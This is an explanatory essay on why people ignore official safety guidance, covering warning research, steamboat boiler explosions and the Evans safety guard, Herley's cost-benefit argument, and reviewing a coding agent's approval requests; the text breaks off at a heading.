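# Why practitioners and the public ignore official safety guidance on hazardous technologies, and what has changed practice

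## What official safety guidance is and what it means to ignore it

Official safety guidance is advice from a government, a standards or expert body, or a technology's maker on how to use a hazardous technology safely. It may or may not have legal backing. Examples range from the leaflet in a ladder's box to a security agency's long document on AI agents. Many of the intended readers do not follow it. Some never see it, some think it is wrong, some trust their own judgment of where the danger lies, and some agree with it but put finishing the job first. People have ignored such guidance since at least the time of steamboat boilers, and they were sometimes right.

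The measure of success is uptake, the share of the intended people who do what the guidance asks. Uptake is best measured by what people do rather than what they say they do, since the two can differ a good deal.

### Advice, rules and warnings

A regulator can punish a firm for breaking a binding rule but, at least in principle, not for ignoring advice. The same document can contain both. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) is an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about attackers who use AI agents to speed up break-ins. The agency urges organisations to install security updates promptly and refers them to one of its Binding Operational Directives for a method of deciding which updates come first. Federal civilian agencies must obey those directives, but for a hospital reading the same alert, the directive is only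 advice.

Voluntary advice can also come to be treated as a requirement. After six security agencies published joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026, the law firm Crowell, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), told organisations to anticipate rising compliance expectations and to build defensible records of how they had reduced the risk. A cautious company may therefore have a legal reason to follow the advice before any law requires it.

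Guidance differs from a general warning mostly in how much the reader has to do. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) divides an effective warning into four parts: a signal word such as DANGER, the hazard, the consequences of exposure, and directions for avoiding it. A sign that reads "Danger: high voltage" has only the first two. Guidance consists largely of the directions, given at length and often with reasons. Other methods can also make a technology safer, such as a guard over a blade, which protects people who read no warnings. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) treat workplace warnings as one of several methods of controlling a hazard.

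### Practitioners and the public

A practitioner builds, runs or maintains the technology as part of their work. Practitioners usually know a lot about the technology, so they weigh official advice against their own experience. They also have employers and deadlines, and much of the harm they can cause is an externality, meaning that it falls on someone other than the person who decides. For example, an engineer who skips a check saves the firm an hour but puts passengers at risk.

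Members of the public meet guidance in two different roles, and advice that works in one can fail badly in the other. *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), an influential report by the US National Research Council, calls them personal action and public debate. Someone deciding whether to smoke, or how fast to take a mountain road, has the final say but no staff of experts to consult. A road sign about hills and curves may be all the driver needs, and a formal risk analysis could do harm. At a hearing about a waste plant, the same person is a citizen with a stake in the decision, and may want the analysis, the assumptions behind it and a chance to argue.

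### Neglect, dispute and folk explanations

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission advises people to run portable generators outdoors, at least 20 feet from the house, because the exhaust contains carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no colour or smell. If three neighbours run theirs in the garage during a power cut, all three are going against this advice.

Neglect means not following guidance because one has not come across it, noticed it, remembered it or given it time. An example is someone who read the manual two years ago and has forgotten it. The term does not imply blame here. It also covers someone who accepts the advice but finds it too much trouble to follow at midnight in the rain.

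The woman next door remembers that the guidance says 20 feet, but she thinks lawyers picked the number. This is an example of dispute, in which a person thinks the guidance is wrong or irrelevant, or that its issuer has no standing to give it.

The family across the street has left the garage door open because everyone they know says that fumes are dangerous once you can smell them. They rely on a folk explanation, a group's shared account of how a danger arises, which differs from the experts' account. Such accounts may be partly right. Moving air does carry the gas away, but an open garage door may not let in enough air.

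The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A bright label on the starter cord might help the man who forgot, but it would do little for the woman who blames the lawyers, and the family with the open door may feel that they have already dealt with the problem. The categories also overlap, because a folk explanation can become a dispute when the experts themselves are uncertain. In 1989 the National Research Council gave the example of the worry that mosquitoes might transmit AIDS. Technical experts agreed that this was too improbable to worry about, but a sceptic could reply that nobody had proved it impossible.

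### The chain from publication to practice

To have a lasting effect, published advice has to reach people, who then have to notice it, understand it, believe it, judge it worth the effort, follow it and keep following it.

This seven-step chain adapts the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which Wogalter and colleagues introduced in 1999. The model begins with a source that sends a warning through a channel to a receiver. According to Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue*, the receiver's attention then switches to the warning and stays there, and the receiver goes on to comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation and possibly behaviour. A block at any stage can stop the process. Surroundings, such as poor lighting or what other people are doing, also affect it. Researchers have since applied the model to computing. A post in Communications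 of the ACM reports that Serge Egelman used it in a doctoral dissertation on security warnings, many of which users dismiss. C-HIP ends with behaviour, but this chain adds a last step because much guidance asks people to repeat the same dull act every day for years.

Some arithmetic shows why uptake is so often low. Let *p*₁ be the share of intended people whom the advice reaches, *p*₂ the share of those who notice it, and so on, each share counting only people who got through the step before. Then

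uptake = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇

If each of the seven steps succeeds with 80% of the people who reach it, uptake is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Raising one step to 100% increases uptake to 0.8⁶, or about 26%, while raising all seven to 85% increases it to about 32%. For half of the people to comply, every step would need a success rate of about 91%.

The 80% is only an illustration, but losses of that size are common. Wogalter and colleagues report that, for pictorial safety symbols, one international standard sets the minimum comprehension level at 67% of the general population, and the American standard sets it at 85%. Some steps lose very few people. In one experiment they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were using. Raising the noticing step from 80% to 98% would still leave uptake at about 26% if the other steps stayed the same.

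One weak step can keep uptake low even when the others work well. If 80% of people get through each of six steps but only 20% get through one other, uptake is about 5%. Fixing the weak step completely would multiply uptake by five, so it is worth finding out where people drop off before spending money on a new leaflet.

However, the steps are not really independent, which limits what the sum can predict. A fuller account of a hazard helps the people who read it, but few will read it if it is too long. A loud alarm gets noticed, but it becomes an annoyance if it often goes off falsely. People also habituate to warnings, paying less attention each time one recurs without consequence. Distrust can affect earlier steps too, since people who do not believe an agency may never open its advice.

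Uptake also depends on whether the same people fail at each step. If researchers test each step separately on the whole population and 80% pass each time, uptake could be 80%, because the same fifth of people fail every step, or zero after five steps, because a different fifth fails each one. The 21% lies between these extremes. Some measures remove steps altogether. If a manufacturer makes the safe setting the default, it applies unless the user changes it, so most users don't need to read or believe any guidance.

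### The deficit model

Officials have often explained low uptake of safety guidance by saying that people do not know enough. Social scientists call this the deficit model. It holds that ignorance of the science makes people hostile or careless, and that experts can fix this by telling them more. Nerlich (2017) looked for the model's origin in the Royal Society's 1985 report on the public understanding of science. Nerlich found no talk of dialogue there, but no denigration of the public either, so some of the model's crudeness may come from its critics. The model has persisted despite much criticism. The article *Why does the idea of the public deficit always return?* attributes this mainly to the habit of giving science absolute authority over what counts as knowledge.

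People sometimes fail to follow safety guidance because they lack information. Someone who does not know that carbon monoxide has no smell, for example, can be told in one sentence. But officials are mistaken when they assume that everyone who does not comply lacks information.

The National Research Council's report is the best-known official break with that assumption. Its Committee on Risk Perception and Communication redefined risk communication as an exchange of information and opinion among individuals, groups and institutions. The committee had been tempted to write about message design, as others had, but found a focus on one-way messages "too limiting".

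Many disputes about risk arose because people differed over which risks they most wanted to avoid and what kind of lives they wanted to lead. In the 1980s, one side pointed to rising life expectancy and the other to catastrophes that had not yet happened and so could not appear in life tables. A National Research Council committee concluded that the available evidence could not settle the matter. The committee also described a common routine in which technical experts assess a risk, managers decide, staff write a message and the organisation sends it out. People who think the organisation ignored certain facts or options along the way will distrust the message even if it is technically sound, and clearer wording cannot fix that. The committee also worried that it would be unfair if agencies merely became more persuasive, because they would push their own views harder while their audiences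 still lacked answers to their questions.

Its main example was a hazardous waste plant in Greensboro, North Carolina. One company had failed to build there after residents, unable to get information, organised against it. A second, ECOFLO, applied in July 1984. Its vice president, Tom Barbee, asked the police and fire departments what a safe site would need, showed neighbours and reporters round the existing plant, and changed the proposal in response to what people told him. The final public hearing lasted 15 minutes. The comparison covers only one town and two different companies, and the committee conceded that ECOFLO had an easier case than most because its plant would reduce the amount of toxic material in the area. The case also concerns consent to a facility, which is quite different from getting people to follow instructions. The committee's wider recommendations relied on a young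 field of research and its members' experience, and it warned that public distrust would probably persist whatever officials did.

The National Research Council's report judged communication about personal choices by whether it left people adequately informed, not by whether they changed their behaviour. A fully informed adult may still smoke, skydive or leave a seat belt unbuckled, and an anti-drug campaign fronted by sports stars may keep some teenagers from addiction without teaching them anything about heroin. Uptake therefore doesn't measure how well informed people are, and some of those who ignore guidance may understand it fully. This argument is strongest where the person who refuses also bears the harm, and much weaker for a practitioner whose shortcut endangers other people.

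### Official AI guidance in late 2026

Most official advice on AI safety comes in four kinds of document, some of which give more direct instructions than others.

International expert reports are the least direct form of official guidance. The current example is the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body whose task is to assess the evidence without prescribing policy.

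In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which contains ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents might act outside their instructions during training or testing. The practices include giving an agent only the access its task requires and building ways to stop it quickly. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models.

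Security agencies also advise organisations that use AI agents. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint guidance (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the version hosted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, recommends never granting agents broad or unrestricted access and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so practice had already moved beyond the advice when it was published.

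Makers' instructions are the official safety guidance closest to the user. In its security documentation for Claude Code, for example, Anthropic asks users to review the commands Claude Code suggests before approving them. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and takes actions such as running commands, sometimes after asking for the user's approval.

### What each kind of evidence can show

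No single method covers all seven steps. Archival research comes closest, because a historian can trace advice from publication to practice over decades and see whether it was right. But the historian cannot rerun events without the advice, and the people who left records may not be typical. Interviews and fieldwork are better for learning why someone ignored an instruction and what the working day looked like when they did, though they usually involve too few people to show how common the reason is. Theories propose mechanisms that might hold across cases, and these need testing against evidence from the other methods.

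Surveys give proportions, but they record only what people say. People may not do what they say they will after seeing a message, and this intention-behaviour gap can make a campaign look far more effective than it was. Records of behaviour, such as logs of how often users click through a warning, avoid this problem, but they rarely show whether a person clicked through out of haste, disagreement or a sound judgement that the warning was a false alarm.

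To find out whether a message causes a change, researchers randomly assign people to see different versions. It also matters which outcome they measure. Wogalter and colleagues note that experiments on warnings variously measure opinions, recall or compliance, and that very little research compares these methods. Actual compliance is hard to study safely because a realistic test may expose volunteers to the hazard. Mayhorn and Wogalter suggest virtual reality as one way to avoid this. Field trials, which test a measure among people in their ordinary work or lives, give the most direct evidence that something changed practice. They are expensive, and when a programme combines training, new equipment and inspections, a trial of the whole programme cannot show which part caused the change.

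## The historical record: steamboat boiler explosions, 1830 to 1862

Until railways reached the American West in the 1850s, steamboats carried most of its settlers and goods, and their boilers often exploded. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 boats blew up on western rivers in the three decades after 1816, compared with 45 in the rest of the country. The federal government paid for experiments on the causes, passed two laws, and then spent several years trying to make steamboat engineers, the men who ran the engines and boilers, use a safety device that many of them hated. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reconstructs the dispute over that device from more than 800 pages of Treasury records.

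### How a boiler failed

A western steamboat carried a row of boilers, often six or eight. Each was an iron cylinder up to 40 feet long, made of riveted plates no more than a quarter of an inch thick. Tubes called flues carried hot gas from the fire through the water inside. Such a boiler could fail in two main ways.

The steam could become too strong for the shell. In a cylinder of diameter *D* and plate thickness *t*, steam at pressure *p* stretches the metal with a stress of

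stress = *pD* / 2*t*

In a boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch plate, steam at 200 pounds per square inch (psi) puts a stress of 16,800 psi on the plate. Good wrought-iron plate could take about three times that, but rivet holes weakened the seams, rust thinned the plates, and some makers stamped bad iron with a false grade. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some boiler iron was said to be seven or eight times weaker than other iron that looked just as good.

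The fire could also soften a flue. Water covered the flues by only about an inch, compared with 14 inches in a locomotive. The pump that refilled the boilers ran off the main engine, so it stopped whenever the boat did. At landings, passengers tended to crowd to one side, which tilted the boat and made water run through the connecting pipes from the higher boilers into the lower ones. The exposed flues could then become red-hot and collapse, throwing scalding water and steam over anyone nearby.

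Much of the force of a boiler explosion came from the hot water inside. At 150 psi, water stays liquid up to about 366°F. When the shell breaks open, the pressure drops and roughly a sixth of that water turns to steam almost at once. A survivor could therefore think something had detonated inside a boiler that had in fact given way under slow, steady pressure.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

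The Franklin Institute was a Philadelphia society, founded in 1824, that promoted the "mechanic arts." In 1830 its members set up a committee on boiler explosions. They had just spent their donors' money on waterpower tests, so they planned only to send out questionnaires. Then the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to pay for more work. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young physicist, listed experiments he thought would cost about $1,500. According to Invention & Technology, this was the first time the federal government had funded private research.

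Bache's group built two small boilers. One was a glass cylinder 14 inches long with brass ends, which let them compare the gauge reading with the true water level. The other was iron, three feet long, and sat in a brick furnace. The group also burst boilers in an abandoned quarry outside the city, where one exploded after they let the steam build up gradually. This contradicted western steamboatmen's belief that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The formula for stress in a boiler's wall has no term for how fast the pressure rises, so a gradual rise can also burst a boiler.

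Two other results seem to contradict each other. One reputable steam engineer had argued that any water pumped into an overheated boiler would flash into steam and burst it. When Bache's group injected water into overheated steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. But when the chemist Walter Johnson plunged red-hot iron into water, every nine pounds of iron produced about a pound of steam. He calculated that this could produce a pressure of 906 psi in a typical boiler.

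Both results are right, because iron and steam store very different amounts of heat. Turning a pound of boiling water into steam takes about 970 British thermal units. A pound of steam gives up only about 50 units when it cools by 100°F, so it can evaporate very little water. The cooling also lowers the pressure by more than the extra steam raises it. Nine pounds of iron cooling by 900°F give up about 970 units, enough to make Johnson's pound of steam. For an engineer whose boiler was low on water, the danger therefore came from the hot metal, not the hot steam above it.

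Johnson also led the first American research on the strength of metals. He built a machine that pulled samples of iron, steel and copper apart at high temperatures. Other tests showed that repeated heating and cooling weakened boiler metal that was not in contact with water.

The work took almost seven years. The Institute sent Congress its report on explosions in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. Its members recommended a system of boiler inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crew, and penalties for breaking the rules. They also agreed with the common opinion that careless or incompetent engineers caused many of the explosions.

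### Rival explanations and why they lasted

One purpose of the experiments was to get rid of bad theories. Some people thought hydrogen collected in the boiler and caught fire, and witnesses reported a blue flame just before the blast. Others blamed electricity, and some suspected lightning ignited the gas.

Scientists had doubtful theories too. James Renwick, a professor at Columbia College in New York, believed that opening the safety valve could cause an explosion, because the drop in pressure would make the water foam up onto hot metal and flash into steam. Bache took this seriously enough to write in 1831 that the valve could stop deserving the name "safety valve".

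Four years after the 1836 report, the Senate Committee on Commerce still told Congress that foam turned instantly to steam when it rose into overheated steam, although the Institute's injection tests had pointed the other way. In the same passage, the committee described water flowing back over red-hot flues, which Johnson's experiments did support. Readers could not have told from the passage which half of the explanation had evidence behind it. In about 1853, inspectors writing questions for engineers seeking a licence still included one on whether gas could explode a boiler.

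These theories were hard to refute from experience. An explosion scattered the boiler and often killed the man who had been watching it. The instruments were also poor. The Senate committee noted that foaming could make the water look four to six inches higher than it was. A western boiler had about one inch to spare, so an engineer could honestly swear that he had had plenty of water when the level had been too low.

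The timing of the explosions also fitted several theories. Of 23 explosions on British steamers, 19 happened while the vessel was stopping or just as the engine started. Low water would explain that, and so would Renwick's theory about the valve. Believers in the hydrogen theory could argue that the gas built up while the engine stood idle. Many engineers had also repeatedly run their boilers at very high pressure without harm, which probably made pressure alone seem an unlikely cause.

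Practical men were no better than professors at choosing between theories. In 1838 three learned men, two of them professors, argued that a set of boilers had burst under slowly rising pressure with enough water inside. Charles Hinman, an engineer, replied that the water must have foamed, causing the man in charge to misjudge how much there was. Hinman said he would rely on practical knowledge and "avoid the tide of theory entirely". He may have been right about that boat, but the quarry tests had already shown that boilers could burst in the way the three men described.

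The explanation that has lasted best is that a boiler burst when the steam put more stress on the iron than it could bear. William Redfield, a steamboat agent who held this view, was less interested in finding a special cause for each explosion than in building stronger boilers and hiring qualified engineers.

### How engineers received the reports

Most engineers probably never saw the 1836 report. The first printing was 500 copies, and the next, of 10,000, did not come until 1848. Those who did read it had trouble understanding it. Cincinnati engineers complained to Congress in 1843 that scientific writers made the subject "most vague, unaccountable, and mysterious". These engineers were not hostile to science, since they held lectures in the engine-building shops and asked for federal money to buy apparatus so that young engineers could do their own experiments. The advice was failing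 at the first steps in the chain from publication to practice, which are reaching engineers and being understood by them.

The best-known refusal came in December 1850, on the day the steamboat *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf. One of its boilers landed in the ladies' cabin of another boat, and the *Knoxville*'s iron safe flew over two boats and hit a third. Captain Thomas Haldeman, who saw the explosion, later wrote to Senator John Davis that a boy had offered the engineer a pamphlet on boiler explosions that day. According to Haldeman, the engineer turned it down, saying that he knew his trade and "had no use for such books".

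The story is almost too neat. Nobody showed that the pamphlet would have saved the *Knoxville*, and Haldeman was not a neutral witness. He had complained for twenty years about ignorant engineers, and he was urging Congress to require a particular safety device on every steamboat. Cadwallader Evans, who wrote the pamphlet, sold that device. Evans explained the Institute's ideas far more clearly than the Institute had, but he also insisted that heat, which his device detected, caused every explosion.

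The engineer was given the information and judged that he didn't need it, which is closer to dispute than to neglect. The pamphlet was partly a sales pitch, and the engineer may also have taken it for just another one, since Bernhardt reports that inventors regularly pestered engineers at the wharves with all sorts of apparatus.

### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress ignored the Institute's recommendations at first. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing at least 120 people. The House then passed a steamboat bill that the Senate had already approved.

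The federal steamboat law of 1838 was weak. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, who lived on small fees and answered to no central board. Congress did not require pressure tests for boilers or licences for engineers. It relied instead on punishment, and crew whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. In lawsuits against owners, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the defendant proved otherwise. Engineers objected that this treated them as guilty until proved innocent.

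By 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce had found that some inspectors were issuing certificates without going aboard, on the master's word that everything was in good order. The law set no penalty for this. The committee thought the Act had helped a little, but about 200 people had died in steamboat accidents over the previous year, more than the earlier average.

One of the law's few technical instructions, to open the safety valve when the boat stopped, may have put engineers who obeyed it at greater risk than those who ignored it. The committee warned that opening the valve without also pumping in water drained the boiler faster and tended to cause the accident the instruction was meant to prevent.

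Much of the pressure for a better law came from engineers themselves. Their associations in Cincinnati and other river cities wanted examinations, licences and inspectors with engineering experience. "Engineers are the inventions that your committee should test", one of them told Congress in 1838. They had a financial motive as well as a public one, because owners had been hiring men with a few weeks' training at lower wages, and licensing would keep those men out.

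In the Act of 1852, Congress gave the engineers' associations most of what they wanted. Two association presidents, Alfred Guthrie and Benjamin Crawford, advised on the bill in Washington and then became supervising inspectors under it. The Act divided the country into nine districts. Local inspectors, many of them experienced engineers, examined and licensed crews and tested each boiler by pumping in water to well above its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would split during the test without exploding. Congress also limited steam pressure to 150 psi, and to 110 psi for a standard 42-inch boiler.

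The new service started quickly. In its first three months, the board at Louisville certified 72 vessels and licensed 263 engineers and assistants. But obeying the law could be difficult. Engineers in Memphis had to travel 310 miles to St. Louis, or 460 to New Orleans, to take an examination, and the board turned some away on arrival because it did not know them. Owners protested that at 110 psi the trip from New Orleans to Louisville would take a month. Boats usually ran at 175 to 200 psi, and inspectors were satisfied if they could keep the pressure to 170.

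In a statistical study for his 1993 doctoral thesis, David Denault found a gradual decline in explosions relative to distance travelled, which had begun well before the new service existed. He adjusted for distance because raw counts mislead when travel is growing, and it grew from 385 million passenger miles in 1838 to 1.6 billion in 1852 and about 2 billion in 1860. He could not show that the service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries. Boats were also becoming larger and more crowded, so each explosion put more people in danger. Bernhardt relies on Denault's study to dispute historians' frequent claim that deaths fell sharply after 1852.

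Denault gave most of the credit to stronger boilers, and traced these largely to government-supported research on materials. If so, official knowledge saved lives mainly by changing how manufacturers built boilers, not how engineers ran them. But enforcement was so patchy that a modest benefit from licensing and inspection would be hard to detect in the figures.

### The Evans safety guard

An ordinary safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high. Bache wanted a device that responded to heat, because he thought a flue could run dry and soften while the pressure stayed normal.

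French law already required boilers in mills and factories to have plates of fusible alloy, a mixture of metals that melts at a fairly low temperature. Bache found that as the alloy began to melt, the steam squeezed out the more liquid part and left a stiff mass that could block the hole. He solved this by sealing the alloy in a tube, where the heat would reach it but the steam would not.

Cadwallader Evans turned this idea into a product. His father, Oliver Evans, had developed the high-pressure engine that western steamboats used. In the 1850 version of his guard, the lower end of a spindle sat in a cup of solid alloy on top of a flue. If the flue overheated, the alloy melted, a weight turned the spindle, and a valve let out steam with a loud noise.

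Engineers complained that early models of the guard went off constantly and might fail when needed. They also feared that Evans would gain a monopoly, and that owners would hire cheaper men once boilers had guards. The owners disliked the price, which ran from $20 for a simple alarm to $150. In 1842 the guard on the *West Wind* went off four or five times as the boat headed upriver from St. Louis. The engineer reset it each time, then lost patience and fastened down the lever, and a flue collapsed. This story also comes from Haldeman. If it is true, the engineer had grown used to an alarm that was probably correct.

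By 1852 only about 135 boats carried Evans's guard. One section of the new Act required fusible alloy on the flues, applied "in a suitable manner". William Gouge, a senior Treasury official, had read Evans's pamphlet and decided that only a device like Evans's was suitable. In April 1854, at the Treasury's urging, the supervising inspectors banned any arrangement that exposed the alloy to steam pressure. This left Evans's guard as the obvious choice. Bernhardt estimates from shipments of alloy that 300 to 400 boats, about half of the western fleet, had the guard by 1856.

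The Treasury was now pressing boats to carry a device for which it had no reliable alloy. Chemists at the Washington Navy Yard tried to make some, but the melting points of their samples corresponded to pressures as much as 40 psi apart. Evans offered to supply his own alloy for $1,500 a year plus expenses, but Gouge refused. In September 1854, when Evans was dead or dying, Gouge suggested that an inspector might obtain samples of Evans's alloy "in a private way" so that a government chemist could analyse them.

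That chemist, James Booth of the United States Mint, found that the most dependable mixture was seven parts tin to four of lead. Near this ratio the two metals melt together at about 361°F, roughly the temperature of steam at 140 psi. An alloy for higher pressures has to melt at a higher temperature, so it needs more lead, which makes it soften gradually. For pressures above 130 psi, Booth could not determine the melting point more closely than 10 to 30 degrees. With two of the lead-rich alloys the uncertainty was 65 degrees, or about 100 psi, which he called "absolutely valueless". His table of melting points, finished in February 1855, stopped at 110 psi.

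Most western boats ran at high pressure. Bernhardt suggests that engineers were filling the guards on their boilers with an alloy meant for low-pressure boilers, which would explain the constant false alarms.

The alloys stamped for higher pressures had the opposite fault. In tests aboard the steamboat *Reindeer* in 1856, those marked 140 and 150 psi melted at temperatures at least 10 to 15 degrees too high. James McCord, an inspector at St. Louis, collected reports from about 80 boats and found that the steam pressure at which the alloys melted varied by 10 to 30 psi.

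Gouge replied to McCord in a memorandum of some 6,000 words. He argued that the alloy measured heat, not pressure, so its melting at different pressures on different boats only proved its usefulness. He was partly right, because steam above a dry flue can be much hotter than its pressure would suggest. But as long as water covers the flues, temperature and pressure rise together, and a good alloy should melt at about the same pressure every time. For Gouge to be right, many of those 80 boats must have been short of water. The *Reindeer* tests made bad alloy the more likely explanation, and Gouge himself conceded that Booth's alloy might not be as good as Evans's. He still accused McCord of undermining the law by enforcing only the parts he found sensible.

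Some engineers disabled the guards. James Curry, an inspector at New Orleans who supported their use, revoked twelve engineers' licences in one year, mostly for weighing down safety valves or fastening down guards and similar equipment. In 1859 federal authorities prosecuted one engineer for tampering, as an example to the rest.

By then most inspectors had also lost faith in the guard, and local boards stopped ordering alloy. In January 1857 Crawford sent Congress an amendment that favoured plugs of pure tin, and in 1858 he pointed to the "signal failures" of the government's alloy. Pure tin has no ingredients to separate and melts at a single temperature, about 449°F. Steam at the boats' normal pressures was cooler than this, so a tin plug stays solid while water covers it and melts only when the metal around it runs dry. It should cause far fewer false alarms, though it does not limit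 pressure. Haldeman, still loyal to Evans's invention, thought the tin plug ridiculous. By the early 1860s the inspectors had quietly abandoned the guard.

### How far the engineers were right

Booth's own experiments confirmed the engineers' main complaint about the alloy, and he came to doubt that Evans had ever made a reliable one for high pressures. The engineers' associations had also called for the water-pressure test while the Act of 1838, which did not require it, was still in force.

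The engineers' case for high pressure was weaker. A boat without reserve power could be swept onto rocks or into another vessel, but that did not make 200 psi safe in a boiler made of thin iron of uncertain quality. According to the Senate committee's 1840 figures, explosions and collapsed flues had killed 886 people, while snags, shipwrecks, gales and collisions together had killed 591, and extra steam would not have prevented many of those. These figures do not support Bernhardt's claim that accidents caused by a lack of power drowned many more passengers than explosions killed. Engineers had also been tying down ordinary safety valves for years before they were given a faulty guard.

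Established engineers may have exaggerated how much of the problem came from unqualified men. A defective boiler plate could kill even a skilled and sober engineer. W. W. Guthrie, an engineer who became an inspector, claimed that not one in twenty of the newcomers could work out the steam pressure from the safety valve. That may have been true, but his profession wanted fewer competitors.

The Treasury's worst mistake was to treat the complaints as disobedience. McCord's reports from 80 boats were probably the best evidence anyone had of how the alloy behaved in service, and Gouge responded by lecturing him on the law. Bache had been right that steam pressure spoiled the alloy and that a sealed tube would prevent this. But engineers had to use the finished device, and for many of them its cost and the nuisance of its false alarms may reasonably have outweighed its benefit.

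### Insurers, boiler codes and software

Insurance alone did not make boilers safer. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce observed that insurance reduced the owners' risk but not the public's. An owner who could recover the price of the boat had less reason to spend money on the boiler.

Insurers changed the incentives for inspection when they began to inspect the boilers they covered. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. The company lost money when an insured boiler exploded, so it had good reason to inspect carefully, unlike the inspectors of 1838, who earned a fee whether or not they went aboard. It could also refuse to cover an owner who would not make repairs.

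Enforceable rules on construction came much later. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state adopted detailed boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first national code in 1915, and states and cities gradually wrote it into law. A construction code depends mostly on the manufacturer getting the design right once, while an operating rule depends on every engineer following it on every shift.

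Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who specialises in safety, compared boilers with software in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, first given as a conference address in 1992. She argued that people widely used high-pressure boilers long before they understood why the boilers burst, and that the same was happening with software that controls dangerous machinery. Inventors had offered safety devices for boilers without a sound understanding of the accidents, and the devices had often disappointed, as the Evans guard did.

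The comparison between boilers and software is weaker for testing. An inspector can pump a boiler above its working pressure and get definite evidence of its strength. Software has no single quantity like pressure to raise, and a program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next.

### The limits of the evidence

Most of what historians know about the guard comes from letters prompted by disputes. An engineer whose guard gave no trouble had little reason to write to Washington. Tampering was a crime, so those who did it mostly kept quiet, and Bernhardt has only circumstantial evidence of how common it was. Nobody can tell from these letters what share of engineers disabled their guards. The letters also come mainly from officials, inspectors, the inventor's circle and organised engineers, with hardly any from the firemen who fed the furnaces.

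The letters are better evidence of motives. Engineers stated their objections at the time, and Booth, who was working for the other side, confirmed the most important one in his laboratory. This shows that practitioners can reject official safety advice for a sound technical reason while also protecting their wages and independence. It does not show how often that happens with other technologies, or whether the engineers would have accepted a guard with a reliable alloy. Some probably would have, but the price and the fear of a monopoly would have remained.

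## Theories of why people reject safety advice

The steamboat engineers resisted the Evans guard because it cost money, it gave false alarms, and they distrusted the people pressing it on them. Most modern theories of why people reject safety advice focus on one reason of this kind and treat the others as minor, so different theories recommend different remedies.

### Herley's cost-benefit argument

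Computer users are notorious for choosing weak passwords and clicking through warnings, and security experts have often put this down to laziness or ignorance. Cormac Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that it is economically rational. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, pointed out that security advice costs every user some effort every day, while an attack harms only a few of them. Advice is worth following only if

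total effort of following it < total harm avoided

If each victim of an attack loses *H* hours, and the advice reduces the share of users who fall victim each year by Δ*p*, then the advice saves an average of Δ*p* × *H* hours per user per year. Following it saves time overall only if it takes less time than that.

In Herley's example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that stopped every attack would therefore save time overall only if following it took each user less than 0.98 seconds a day. If it stopped only half of them, the limit would be about half a second.

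Following safety advice can take far more time than it saves. Experts told users to inspect web addresses to avoid phishing, in which a fake website collects people's passwords. Herley estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user a year. A user who spent one minute a day reading addresses would lose 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much.

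Herley thought experts missed this because they described the worst case, while users cared about the average one. For phishing, the harm to a victim is 270 times the average harm across all users. Experts also treated users' time as if it had no value. One official American list contained 51 security tips, each leading to at least a page of text. Nobody has time to follow them all, so when users adopt a new tip, they tend to drop an old one.

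Some of the advice had no visible benefit. Browsers warn users when they cannot verify a website's certificate, but Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm, partly because phishing sites rarely used certificates and so did not trigger it. Users who clicked through the warnings had learned to do so from a long run of false alarms, much as engineers had with the Evans guard.

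If Herley is right, explaining the danger better will change little, because people who understand it will still skip the advice. Uptake should rise if the advice takes less effort or goes only to people at high risk. He recommended measuring how often attacks succeed, retiring obsolete advice, ranking the rest by importance and aiming it at the users most likely to become victims. He thought most security advice had some benefit, but too little to justify the effort.

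### A developer with 100 approval requests a day

The same calculation applies to the advice to review a coding agent's commands before approving them. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and the developer needs 5 seconds to read each request carefully, reviewing them takes 500 seconds a day, or about 33 hours over 240 working days.

Careful reading would therefore have to prevent the loss of more than 33 hours a year. If a bad command typically takes 10 hours to repair, the developer would have to catch more than three a year, or about one in every 7,200 requests. If bad commands are much rarer than that, approving everything unread saves the developer time on average. This calculation also understates the burden of following the advice, because it leaves out the disruption of being interrupted 100 times.

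A better design could change the answer. If the agent asked the developer about only the five riskiest commands each day, reading them would take less than two hours a year. If those five included nearly all the dangerous commands, the developer would get almost the same protection with a twentieth of the effort.

Attackers can also exploit people's habit of approving requests without reading them. Some login systems used to show a code on two devices and ask the user to approve the login if the codes matched. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) no longer allow this method, because people may approve the login without comparing the codes. Attackers have sent repeated requests until the user approved one to make them stop.

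### Harm to others and rare catastrophes

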